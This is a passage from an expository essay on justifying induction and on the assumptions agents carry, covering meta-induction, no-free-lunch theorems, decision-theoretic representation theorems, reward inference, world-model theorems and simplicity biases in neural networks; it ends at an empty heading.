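In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction without assuming that nature is uniform. He accepted that nobody could prove that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method does. His version of induction, the straight rule, uses the frequency observed so far as an estimate of the long-run frequency. If choosing left has been rewarded in 70 of 100 rounds, the rule's estimate is 70 per cent.

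1. Either the frequency of left payouts settles down to a limit or it does not.
2. If it does, the straight rule's estimates approach that limit.
3. If it does not, there is no limit for any method to find.
4. So the straight rule finds the limit if any method can.

This argument is valid, but infinitely many other rules pass the same test. One such rule adds 20 percentage points to every estimate for the first million rounds and then follows the straight rule. The argument therefore gives no reason to trust the straight rule's estimate today.

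A worse problem is that a player can predict payouts perfectly even when their frequencies have no limit. Suppose the machine pays left once, right twice, left four times, and keeps doubling the run. The frequency of left keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds, but anyone who knows the pattern wins every round. A clairvoyant could win every round even without a pattern. Reichenbach replied that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's successes and infer that they will continue. Sterkenburg points out that Reichenbach never made this precise, and it is hard to see how one rule could work on the payouts and on other people's predictions at once.

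### Induction about methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes between object-induction, which predicts events from past events, and meta-induction, which weights methods of prediction by their past success. His justification of induction has two steps.

1. It is a mathematical theorem that a suitable form of meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method, whatever happens.
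2. As a matter of experience, object-induction has so far been more successful than its rivals, such as astrology. Meta-induction therefore favours it now.

Hume objected that experience can support induction only if one already trusts induction. Schurz's second step appeals to experience, but his first step, which justifies that appeal, rests on a proof and makes no claim about the future.

The proof also distinguishes the inductive player from the anti-inductive one, which Yudkowsky's self-examination struggled to do because both were equally confident. Consider an anti-Hedge player who doubles an adviser's weight after each mistake. If left pays in ten rounds running, she expects to lose about 8.7 of them with Ada and Ben as advisers, while Ada loses none. Her regret grows with almost every further round. A Hedge player who halves the weights expects to lose about 1.3 of the ten. No sequence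 of payouts can make a well-tuned Hedge player's regret grow like the anti-Hedge player's, and showing this does not require induction. However, the proof can persuade only a listener who can follow it and wants low regret.

According to Sterkenburg, Schurz objects that the coin-tossing assumes events are independent of the player's random choice, which he says a fully general answer to Hume should not assume. Schurz prefers a group of meta-inductivists who divide their choices in proportion to the weights. If the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, 10 players out of 30 would pull left and 20 would pull right. The guarantee then applies to the group's average result. Sterkenburg finds it simpler to let a single forecaster announce a probability.

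### Wolpert's objection

Schurz's first step is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, although they seem to rule it out by showing that all methods do equally well on average over every possible order of payouts. Three rounds with Ada and Ben show this compatibility. The Hedge player again halves weights after mistakes.

| Payouts | Expected loss with Hedge | Expected loss with a coin |
|---|---|---|
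| LLL or RRR | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| LLR or RRL | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| LRL or RLR | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| LRR or RLL | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Average over all eight | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Hedge gains a lot in two cases and loses a little in the other six. Wolpert explains that his theorems compare the average of each method taken separately, whereas regret bounds concern how the methods' losses vary together from one sequence to the next. He accepts the bounds but denies that they solve Hume's problem. He argues that only expected loss matters under the usual Bayesian decision theory, so such a head-to-head advantage gives no reason to prefer a method. He adds that the guarantees do little to support scientific practice, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and do not switch after every observation.

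Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the tie depends on giving every sequence of payouts the same probability. Over an endless game, that prior gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods, although there are uncountably many of them. He argues that Wolpert's theorem about averaging over all priors does not remove this dependence, because it brings the uniform prior back at a higher level. He illustrates this by treating every fixed chance of a payout as equally likely, which gives the next event a probability of one half. This is a poor illustration, because that prior leads to Laplace's rule, under which past events change the predictions. But his conclusion is right, because averaging evenly over all probability distributions on whole sequences gives each sequence the same probability.

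For short games, Schurz argues that a method should do very well where the world is regular and avoid heavy losses where it is not. Meta-induction does both, with a small regret. This standard of success is reasonable, but an agent must already hold it. Someone certain that a fair coin decides each round has no reason to prefer or avoid Hedge.

Wolpert also challenges the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. He shows that under some prior, cross-validation does worse than random guessing and its opposite does better. Schurz grants this but answers that the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If she can see what the opposite method predicts, she can add it to her pool, and her success will then approach that of the opposite method wherever it is the best available. Ebtekar and colleagues drew on this restriction for their idea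 of accessibility, since agents can't be faulted for not using a method that nobody could use.

### From methods to science

Sterkenburg's objections mainly concern what the theorem can do for science. He thinks the argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction, but notes that favouring a method is not the same as following it. Suppose science competes with 1,000 rivals that all predict the opposite, and each mistake halves a method's weight. If science has made 10 fewer mistakes than each rival, it has 1,024 times the weight of any one of them, but only about half of the total. With 20 fewer mistakes, it has 99.9 per cent. So the second step works only if science has been far more successful than its competitors.

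Even then, the argument justifies following science only for now. A method with a large lead can later start failing, and a meta-inductivist would eventually abandon it. Schurz (2024) takes up this objection in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*. The objection matters less to an agent choosing between levers than to a philosopher of science, because an agent that can revise its weights after every round only needs to choose its next action.

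The pool causes more trouble because people keep inventing methods. Sterkenburg argues in a 2019 follow-up paper that a justification of induction has to cover an expanding pool. The guarantee extends to such a pool if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Without some such limit, the pool could grow as fast as the number of possible sequences, and the player would do no better than by tossing a coin.

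Others accept the theorem but question the move from meta-induction to object-induction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, doubts that the justification transfers, and *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-inductive Approach to Induction* finds obstacles to the move even after granting the first step. One difficulty is Goodman's riddle. A method that agrees with science until tonight and contradicts it from tomorrow has the same track record as science so far. If both start with equal weights in the pool, they will still have equal weights tomorrow, and their opposing predictions will cancel out.

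Schurz rules out such methods by requiring natural descriptions of events, which Sterkenburg considers a weak response. Sterkenburg suggests comparing science only with alternatives that people actually propose, such as horoscopes. That is sensible, and Hedge would recover quickly from one such impostor anyway, because the impostor would lose weight after its first wrong prediction. But someone still has to decide which methods to admit.

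## Are the assumptions in the agent or in our description of it?

The Hedge player needs no view of how the machine works, but an observer can easily attribute one to her. She follows advisers who have done well, so the observer may conclude that she assumes good advisers stay good. A defender of the argument in steps can do the same with any agent that acts sensibly, and claim that assumptions are always present, even where nobody put them in. Whether this helps the argument depends on whether the observer has found a state of the agent that guides its choices or only a convenient summary of them.

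### Reading beliefs off choices

Suppose we offer a player either one token for certain or a ticket worth three tokens if the left lever pays next and nothing if the right one does. If q is her probability for left and each token is worth the same to her, the ticket has an expected value of 3q. If she takes the ticket, she acts as if q were at least 1/3. If she would rather have two certain tokens than the same ticket, she acts as if q were at most 2/3. Further offers narrow the range. In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs by bets. The method is attractive because it doesn't require asking the player what she believes.

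Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an act by what it leads to in each possible state of the world, and set conditions on how an agent ranks acts. In words, the main ones are:

- **Complete ranking.** The agent can compare any two acts, including imaginary ones, and its ranking has no cycles.
- **The sure-thing principle.** If two acts have the same result in some states, those states make no difference to which act it prefers.
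- **Stable tastes.** It ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state.
- **Stable odds.** Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- **Something at stake.** It prefers at least one outcome to another.
- **Fine divisions.** The states can be split into events so unlikely that changing the outcome in one of them never reverses a strict preference.

If an agent meets these conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of values, under which it always prefers the act with the higher expected value. The scale is also unique, except for its zero point and unit. The theorem derives both halves of step 2, a view of the world and a view of what is worth having, from preferences alone.

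The fifth condition excludes an agent that wants nothing, since indifferent choices reveal no beliefs. The other conditions exclude many people. In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins both of these bets, so the second choice suggests that they think black is more probable than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. These people dislike bets with unknown odds, which isn't a sign that they act at random.

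### Choices that nothing beats

Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion in the 1940s, starting from admissibility instead of consistent preferences. An option is admissible if no other option does better in one state without doing worse in another. In its simplest form, Wald's complete class theorem covers problems with finitely many states and options, known losses, and an agent that may randomise. Every admissible option in such a problem has the best expected result, perhaps tied with others, under some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible options are only limits of options that are best under a prior.

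Suppose a player may pull a lever, toss a coin to choose one, or walk away with 0.6 of a token.

| Option | Result if left pays | Result if right pays | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 or more |
| Pull right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 or less |
| Walk away | 0.6 | 0.6 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

Walking away beats the coin in both states, and the coin is the only option in the table that no prior makes best. To see why these two properties go together, we can plot each option as a point, using its results in the two states as coordinates. Because the agent can mix options, the points it can reach form a region without dents. An admissible point lies on the region's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives probabilities for the two states that make that point best.

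A player who walks away therefore acts as if q were between 0.4 and 0.6. But she may have no view of the levers and just want the best guaranteed result, which is the 0.6 she gets by walking away. Wald's theorem shows that some prior would lead to her choice, but not whether one actually did. If the world can respond in any computable way to what an agent does, even the brick's policy is optimal for some prior, so being optimal for some prior no longer distinguishes one policy from another.

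### The same choices with other beliefs

In the ticket calculation, we assumed that tokens are worth the same whichever lever pays. Suppose they are worth w times as much to the player when left pays, perhaps because left pays on hot days and tokens buy ice cream. The ticket is then worth 3qw, and the certain token is worth qw + (1 − q). She should take the ticket if q is at least 1/(1 + 2w). With w = 1 this is 1/3, as before. With w = 2 it falls to 1/5, and with w = ½ it rises to 1/2.

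An agent's choices depend on probability multiplied by value, so an observer can raise the probability of a state, lower the value of outcomes in that state to match, and predict the same behaviour. Savage's conditions allow this because they require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order across states, but not to care about them equally strongly in every state. His probabilities are unique only if we also adopt the convention that an outcome has the same value in every state.

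Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He imagined a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet that pays if she survives, even if he thinks she probably won't, because money would mean little to him without her. If we inferred his belief from the bet, we would think he was far more optimistic than he is.

### Goals and ways of planning

An observer who wants to know an agent's goals has the same difficulty, and it gets worse if the agent makes mistakes. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's actions and estimates what reward she is pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill,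 biases and false beliefs. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

The proof is short because, for any reward, one can choose a planner that produces the observed policy. For example, a player might always pull left, although left pays in only 20 per cent of rounds and right pays in the rest.

| Goal | Way of planning |
|---|---|
| Get tokens | Plans well, but wrongly believes that left pays more |
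| Avoid tokens | Plans well with true beliefs |
| Pull the left lever | Does whatever scores highest at once |
| Avoid pulling the left lever | Does whatever scores lowest at once |
| None | Pulls left whatever the goal is |

All five rows predict every pull correctly, so watching her for longer cannot tell them apart. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour, which a planner can also account for. An assistant that picks the wrong row could do a lot of harm. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

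The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse.

1. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy. So a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. The last three rows of the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
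3. A realistic account of a person has to include much more, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she will pay for wine by less.
4. A learner that prefers short explanations will therefore favour the last three rows over the realistic one.

We also cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person has a particular goal or its opposite. If we reverse her goal and make her planner reverse it back, her behavior stays the same and the program grows by only two negations.

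The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that participants in a 1974 experiment sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Like any result based on program length, this one depends on the programming language. But the conjecture is plausible, and the other steps are hard to dispute.

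Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they plan, which no observation of behaviour can supply. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. However, the result applies to observers who see only a person's behaviour, not what produces it. An observer who looked inside the lever player and found a counter guiding her pulls would have evidence that the pulls alone don't provide, although the observer would still have to decide whether the counter records a goal.

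Later work has mostly studied how accurate the observer's assumptions must be, without removing the need for them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors in a model of human behaviour still allow a program to infer the right reward. It mentions that such errors can be reduced by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments from 2021 in which a wrong model led to large errors about the reward and a better model led to smaller ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt to learn the planner promising, but even that attempt starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, and then adjusts for their systematic mistakes.

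### What a capable agent must contain

So far, an observer has looked for beliefs that would make an agent's choices sensible, whether or not those beliefs are true. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead start from an agent that succeeds and ask what they can learn about the real world from its policy. "World model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

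Their theorem has two sets of conditions.

- **The environment** has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- **The agent** accepts goals as instructions and does not randomise. A goal may have up to n sub-goals in sequence, and may offer alternatives. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

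If P is the true probability of a transition, anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error can be at most about 0.05. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the error may be as large as 0.14. Extending the goals to 20,001 sub-goals reduces this limit to about 0.014.

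The experimenter extracts a probability from the agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose each pull on the left gives a reward with probability 0.7, and the agent must press a green or a red button before it starts. It meets the goal if it presses green and then gets at most k rewards in ten pulls on the left, or if it presses red and then gets more than k. The agent cannot affect the number of rewards, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the likelier alternative.

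| k | Chance of at most k payouts | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

The best agent switches to green at k = 7, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10 without seeing the lever move. If δ is 0.5, the agent may press the wrong button when the larger chance is less than twice the smaller. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

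Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals based on up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 with the shortest records to 0.034 with the longest. The error fell even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions.

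But each agent in this experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it. So the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the researchers had built in, but it is little evidence that other kinds of agent acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from an agent trained without an explicit model to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. The researchers extracted a model from the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action. A second agent trained inside that model did nearly as well as possible on three tasks, and better original agents yielded more accurate models. Unlike the either-or method, this method requires access to the agent's estimates as well as its choices.

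### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals that its next action must achieve, we cannot use its policy to bound any transition probability. For example, if both levers pay equally often, pulling either is optimal, whether they pay 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. An agent that takes one round at a time needs to know at most which lever is better, and it can be right without knowing even that, as the brick on the better lever is.

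Agents with one long-term goal may also need to know little about their environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) describes the either-or goals as unnatural and instead considers policies that are optimal for a single reward. It measures how much information these policies contain about their environment, which is only part of the total. The theorem also requires the agent to be competent. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent falls short of this requirement, someone can construct a different model of the world in which the same policy would meet it, so the observer must again choose between descriptions.

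Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that cannot see the whole state. The agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. This threshold is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between green and red always succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate, but its presses contain no information. Cifuentes also needs fewer goals, since each can have only two alternatives. The extension fails if goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent that observes nothing can be perfect at such goals in any world.

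For agents within its scope, the theorem is good support for step 2 of the argument, because success at many long tasks requires information about what actions do. It does not support step 3. The agents in the experiment got their models from data, and a view derived from data is not itself an assumption.

The information also doesn't have to take the form of a premise. Suppose someone prints the last column of the button table and builds a device that looks up k and presses the listed button. The column contains the information that left pays about 70 per cent of the time, but this isn't written in any entry and the device never reasons from it. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, but make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan.

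### The thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the two readings differ less than they seem to. His intentional stance is a strategy for predicting things by treating them as rational agents. We work out what a thing ought to believe and want, then expect it to act sensibly given those beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" it is at 17. Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable in this way, and that thermostats and people differ only in degree.

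*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs. The paper defines a regulator as a device that can keep itself or its surroundings within a range the observer counts as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The observer assigns a set of possible situations to each internal state of the device, so that the sets change as a reasoner's beliefs would when new information arrives.

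These beliefs can be trivial. If a room's temperature stays within the range by itself, a brick on the floor qualifies as a regulator, with the single unchanging belief that the temperature is somewhere in the range. The observer also decides what counts as good, and a different decision can give the same device different beliefs. But Virgo and colleagues do not regard such descriptions as arbitrary, because the regularities that make them possible are real properties of the system. Dennett made a similar point in 1991.

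A description that fits an agent's behaviour in familiar situations may still fail in new ones. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) accepts that no fact independent of observers settles whether something is an agent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a description's success in familiar situations does not explain why it should work in new ones. He was concerned with AI systems that might behave in new and dangerous ways once in use, and thought that predicting this requires more, such as knowledge of their mechanisms or inductive biases. jbkjr replied that one can also require the description to work in new situations, but agreed that it would then have to mirror what causes the behaviour.

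The device that pulls whichever lever won last illustrates Shah's point. We can predict all its pulls by saying that it believes winning levers keep winning. A player who stores the number 0.9 as the chance of a repeat makes the same pulls, but she can also use the number to price a ticket, answer a question or decide whether to leave. If someone changes it to 0.1, all of these change together. The device has no state that it can use in these ways, so the description stops being useful once we offer it a ticket. This gives "real state" a fairly clear meaning, though it is a matter of degree, because some states guide more kinds of decision than others.

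If assumptions are summaries, the claim that every agent has them is very hard to refute. No single set of probabilities fits Ellsberg's bettors, but a looser description, such as a range of probabilities, can. However, the claim then excludes nothing. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign a world model and a set of values even to a policy that chooses at random. Random action is then no longer what remains when an agent has no assumptions, so step 5 loses its meaning.

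If assumptions are real states of the agent, the claim can be false, so it is worth testing. The argument then makes a serious case about agents that pursue many long goals, but it no longer covers the brick, the device and perhaps most thermostats. It also has to rely on the counting proof for step 3, and the bias that a learner needs could be a real property of how it works, like the measurable biases of neural networks, without being a premise.

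The argument seems to cover everything only when it uses both readings at once. The claim that every agent has assumptions relies on treating them as an observer's summary of the agent, while the claim that an agent would be helpless without them relies on treating them as parts of the agent. But a summary can't be removed the way a part can. An observer may say that the brick assumes the left lever pays, and the only way to remove that assumption is to hang the brick somewhere else.

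## What assumptions does a neural network carry before and after training?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. It multiplies its inputs by some of these weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple formula called an activation function, and repeats this in several layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes assumptions into individual weights, but the counting proof implies that a network that generalises must get a bias from somewhere. Researchers can measure and change this bias, so it is more than an observer's summary of what the network does.

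A small network could play the levers using seven inputs, one for each of the last seven rounds. Each input is 1 if left paid and 0 if right paid. The network pulls left if its output is above zero and right otherwise. Researchers call a network that chooses actions a policy network.

### Encoding and architecture

The designer makes the first assumptions by choosing the inputs. A network given only the last seven winners cannot learn a pattern that depends on earlier rounds. The choice of inputs also makes some patterns easier to learn than others. If a machine's winner alternates each round, this network can predict it by reversing the most recent winner. If the only input were the round number, the network's output would have to change sign 99 times over 100 rounds. Either input contains enough information to win every round, but a network that favours outputs that change slowly with the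 input will learn the pattern much more easily from the winners.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies this difficulty in tables of data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks mostly did worse than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The gap disappeared when the researchers used training to design the activation functions. Networks that also learned a separate transformation for each input column did best, and sometimes beat the trees.

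The architecture, or arrangement of layers and connections, adds further assumptions. The standard example is convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Suppose a filter has weights (−1, 1) and is applied to a row of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. At each position, it subtracts the left pixel from its right neighbour.

- The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.
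- The row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

The filter responds to an edge wherever it is, so a filter trained only on edges near the left side will also detect edges on the right. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so it needs 30 weights for this row instead of two and has to learn about each position separately.

Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern matters in the same way everywhere. Some networks keep only a filter's largest response, which discards the pattern's position. This is useful for recognising a cat anywhere in a photograph, but such a network could not read a form on which a tick in the left box means yes and a tick in the right box means no. More training would not help, because the filter's largest response is the same whichever box is ticked.

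Designers now build in less of this kind of structure. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that networks with little built in beyond convolution had overtaken programs with hand-designed visual features. They add that convolutional networks have since largely given way to architectures with weaker built-in structure. These newer architectures still have biases, including some that are present before training and that nobody put there deliberately.

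### Random weights, simple functions

Designers usually start a network with random weights, but this doesn't make every function equally likely, even for a single unit. Suppose a unit sees only the last two winners, x₁ and x₂, and pulls left if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. We draw w₁, w₂ and b independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. There are four possible histories, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for responding to them.

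| Rule | Chance with random weights | Chance if all 16 rules are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the same lever, whichever it is | 13/24, about 54% | 12.5% |
| Pull whichever lever won last | 1/24, about 4% | 6.25% |
| Pull left only if the last two winners differ | 0 | 6.25% |

The unit ignores its inputs over a wide range of weights and copies the last winner over a narrow range, but no choice of weights makes it follow the third rule. Larger networks can compute the third rule, but they too are far more likely to compute some functions than others.

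Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had the same form as our lever player, with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It had two hidden layers of 40 units each. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

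If all functions had been equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. Instead, some functions appeared many times. The counts fitted a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, the second most common about 1 in 178, the third about 1 in 267, and so on. If the curve holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but the draws can confirm only the top of that range.

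The common functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and applied a Lempel–Ziv compression method, which stores each new piece of a string in a dictionary. A repetitive string, such as the 128 ones that represent "always pull left", needs only a small dictionary. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the result.

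### Weakening the bias

This experiment did not show that the bias is what makes networks generalise, because the researchers had no good way to weaken it and measure the effect. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer network with an S-shaped activation function called tanh. With a large spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the preference for simple functions weakens.

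They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the test inputs, as the counting proof predicts. The network with the stronger bias did much better than the one with the weaker bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

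Even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are far more numerous, with roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to have one complexity as another. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for the stronger bias. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2^(0.1 × 80) = 256 times as probable as those of complexity 20, so the learner will usually end up with a function that is too complex.

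The preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that in the most chaotic limit all functions become equally probable. A network can therefore have a uniform prior, but such a network would learn nothing about unseen cases.

Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two standard image datasets. Larger initial weights and more layers made the networks more likely to start with complex functions and led to more errors on new images. They could not calculate the probabilities as fully for networks of this size, so the evidence for the same explanation is the similarity of the results.

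### An untrained network at the levers

The seven-input network already has a complete policy before training, because its random initial weights determine which lever it pulls after each of the 128 possible histories. This policy is probably simple, such as pulling the same lever after nearly every history.

On average, an untrained network does no better than chance. Reversing the signs in its final layer gives a mirror image that pulls right whenever the original pulls left. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the two networks are equally likely too. When the machine's order of payouts doesn't depend on what anyone pulls, exactly one of the pair wins each round. The average win rate over all untrained networks is therefore one half, whatever that order is. An individual network can do much better or worse, as the brick can.

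The network also pulls levers without a purpose. It registers which lever gave a token, but nothing in it makes tokens worth pursuing. It would pull the same levers if the machine gave electric shocks instead.

Many policy networks output a probability for each action and then use those probabilities to sample an action. Designers often keep the probabilities nearly equal at first so that the network tries a variety of actions during training. The network's early choices resemble coin tosses only because the designer made the odds nearly even.

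Untrained language models also favor some outputs over others. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that transformers, the architecture behind most of these models, produce low-complexity sequences when their weights are random. An untrained network is therefore another counterexample to step 5 of the argument, because it has no premises but need not act at random or do nothing.

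### Which design choices matter

*Neural Redshift* also investigated where the preference for simplicity comes from. The researchers gave many kinds of network random weights and measured how quickly the outputs varied as the inputs changed, along with two other signs of complexity.

| Design choice | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged | lower |
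| Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard range | lower |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | lower |
| More units per layer | none |
| More layers, or larger weights | higher, but hardly at all with ReLU |
| Multiplying internal values by one another | higher |

Neural networks are biased toward some level of complexity, which depends on their components. Popular components set that level low, but not all networks are biased toward simplicity. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward either slowly or rapidly varying outputs. Its output looked like white noise when its weights were random, and it was practically useless after training.

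The later experiments with learned activation functions show that a low setting is not always best, and that changing the form of the answer can change which bias works best. When the task was to sort images into categories, the learned functions were very similar to those already in use and improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers then used the same images but asked for the label as a number, so that a picture of a seven had to produce an output near 7. On this task, the learned functions were clearly better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions.

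### What training adds

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. The algorithm measures the error on some examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many times. If many settings of the weights fit the examples, the algorithm and its starting point determine which one the network ends up with.

Suppose a small network predicts a machine's payout as w₁ × lamp + w₂ × bell, where lamp and bell are 1 when on and 0 when off. In every training example, both are on and the machine pays two tokens. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit these examples perfectly, so the examples don't determine what the network should predict when only the lamp is on. Since both inputs are always 1, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount.

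- From a start of (0, 0), the weights end at (1, 1), and the network predicts one token for the lamp alone.
- From a start of (3, 0), they end at (2.5, −0.5), and it predicts two and a half.

The data determine the sum of the weights, but their difference keeps its initial value, and a million more examples of the same kind would not change it. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reports that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that in linear models with at least as many inputs as examples, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that fit is (1, 1), which gradient descent reaches when both weights start at zero.

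Deep networks are harder to analyse, but much of their bias seems to be in place before gradient descent begins. In principle, one could train a network by drawing random weights until a set fits all the examples. Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent leads to roughly the same distribution of functions as this random sampling. *Neural Redshift* cites work in which networks trained without gradients generalised as often as those trained with them.

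The training algorithm can still contribute a lot. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised network with one hidden layer that learns a function of only a few combinations of the inputs. It proves that a noisy form of gradient descent can find those combinations, even though its objective penalises concentrating the weights on them. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases beyond the initial preference for simplicity.

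The training data can override many of these biases. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m randomly chosen examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, it fits ten examples about 35 per cent of the time, and 64 examples about 0.1 per cent of the time. With more examples, training finds functions closer in complexity to the target.

But people choose and label the examples, and those examples may not settle which feature a network learns. If every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, then cows and grass are like the lamp and the bell, and a network may learn to recognise either. Experiments by Teney and colleagues in 2025 showed that the choice of activation function can determine which of several features a network relies on.

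Fine-tuning is a later round of training, usually on fewer examples, that starts from the trained weights. Suppose the lamp-and-bell network has reached (1, 1), and we fine-tune it on examples in which the lamp alone yields two tokens. The bell's input is 0, so only the first weight changes, and the weights end at (2, 1). The network now correctly predicts two tokens for the lamp alone, but it predicts three when both are on, although the original examples always yielded two. It also still predicts one token for the bell alone, which no example in either round supports. The trained weights play the role in fine-tuning that the initial weights played in the first round, so what the network learned from evidence in one round works as a prior in the next.

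### Learning random labels

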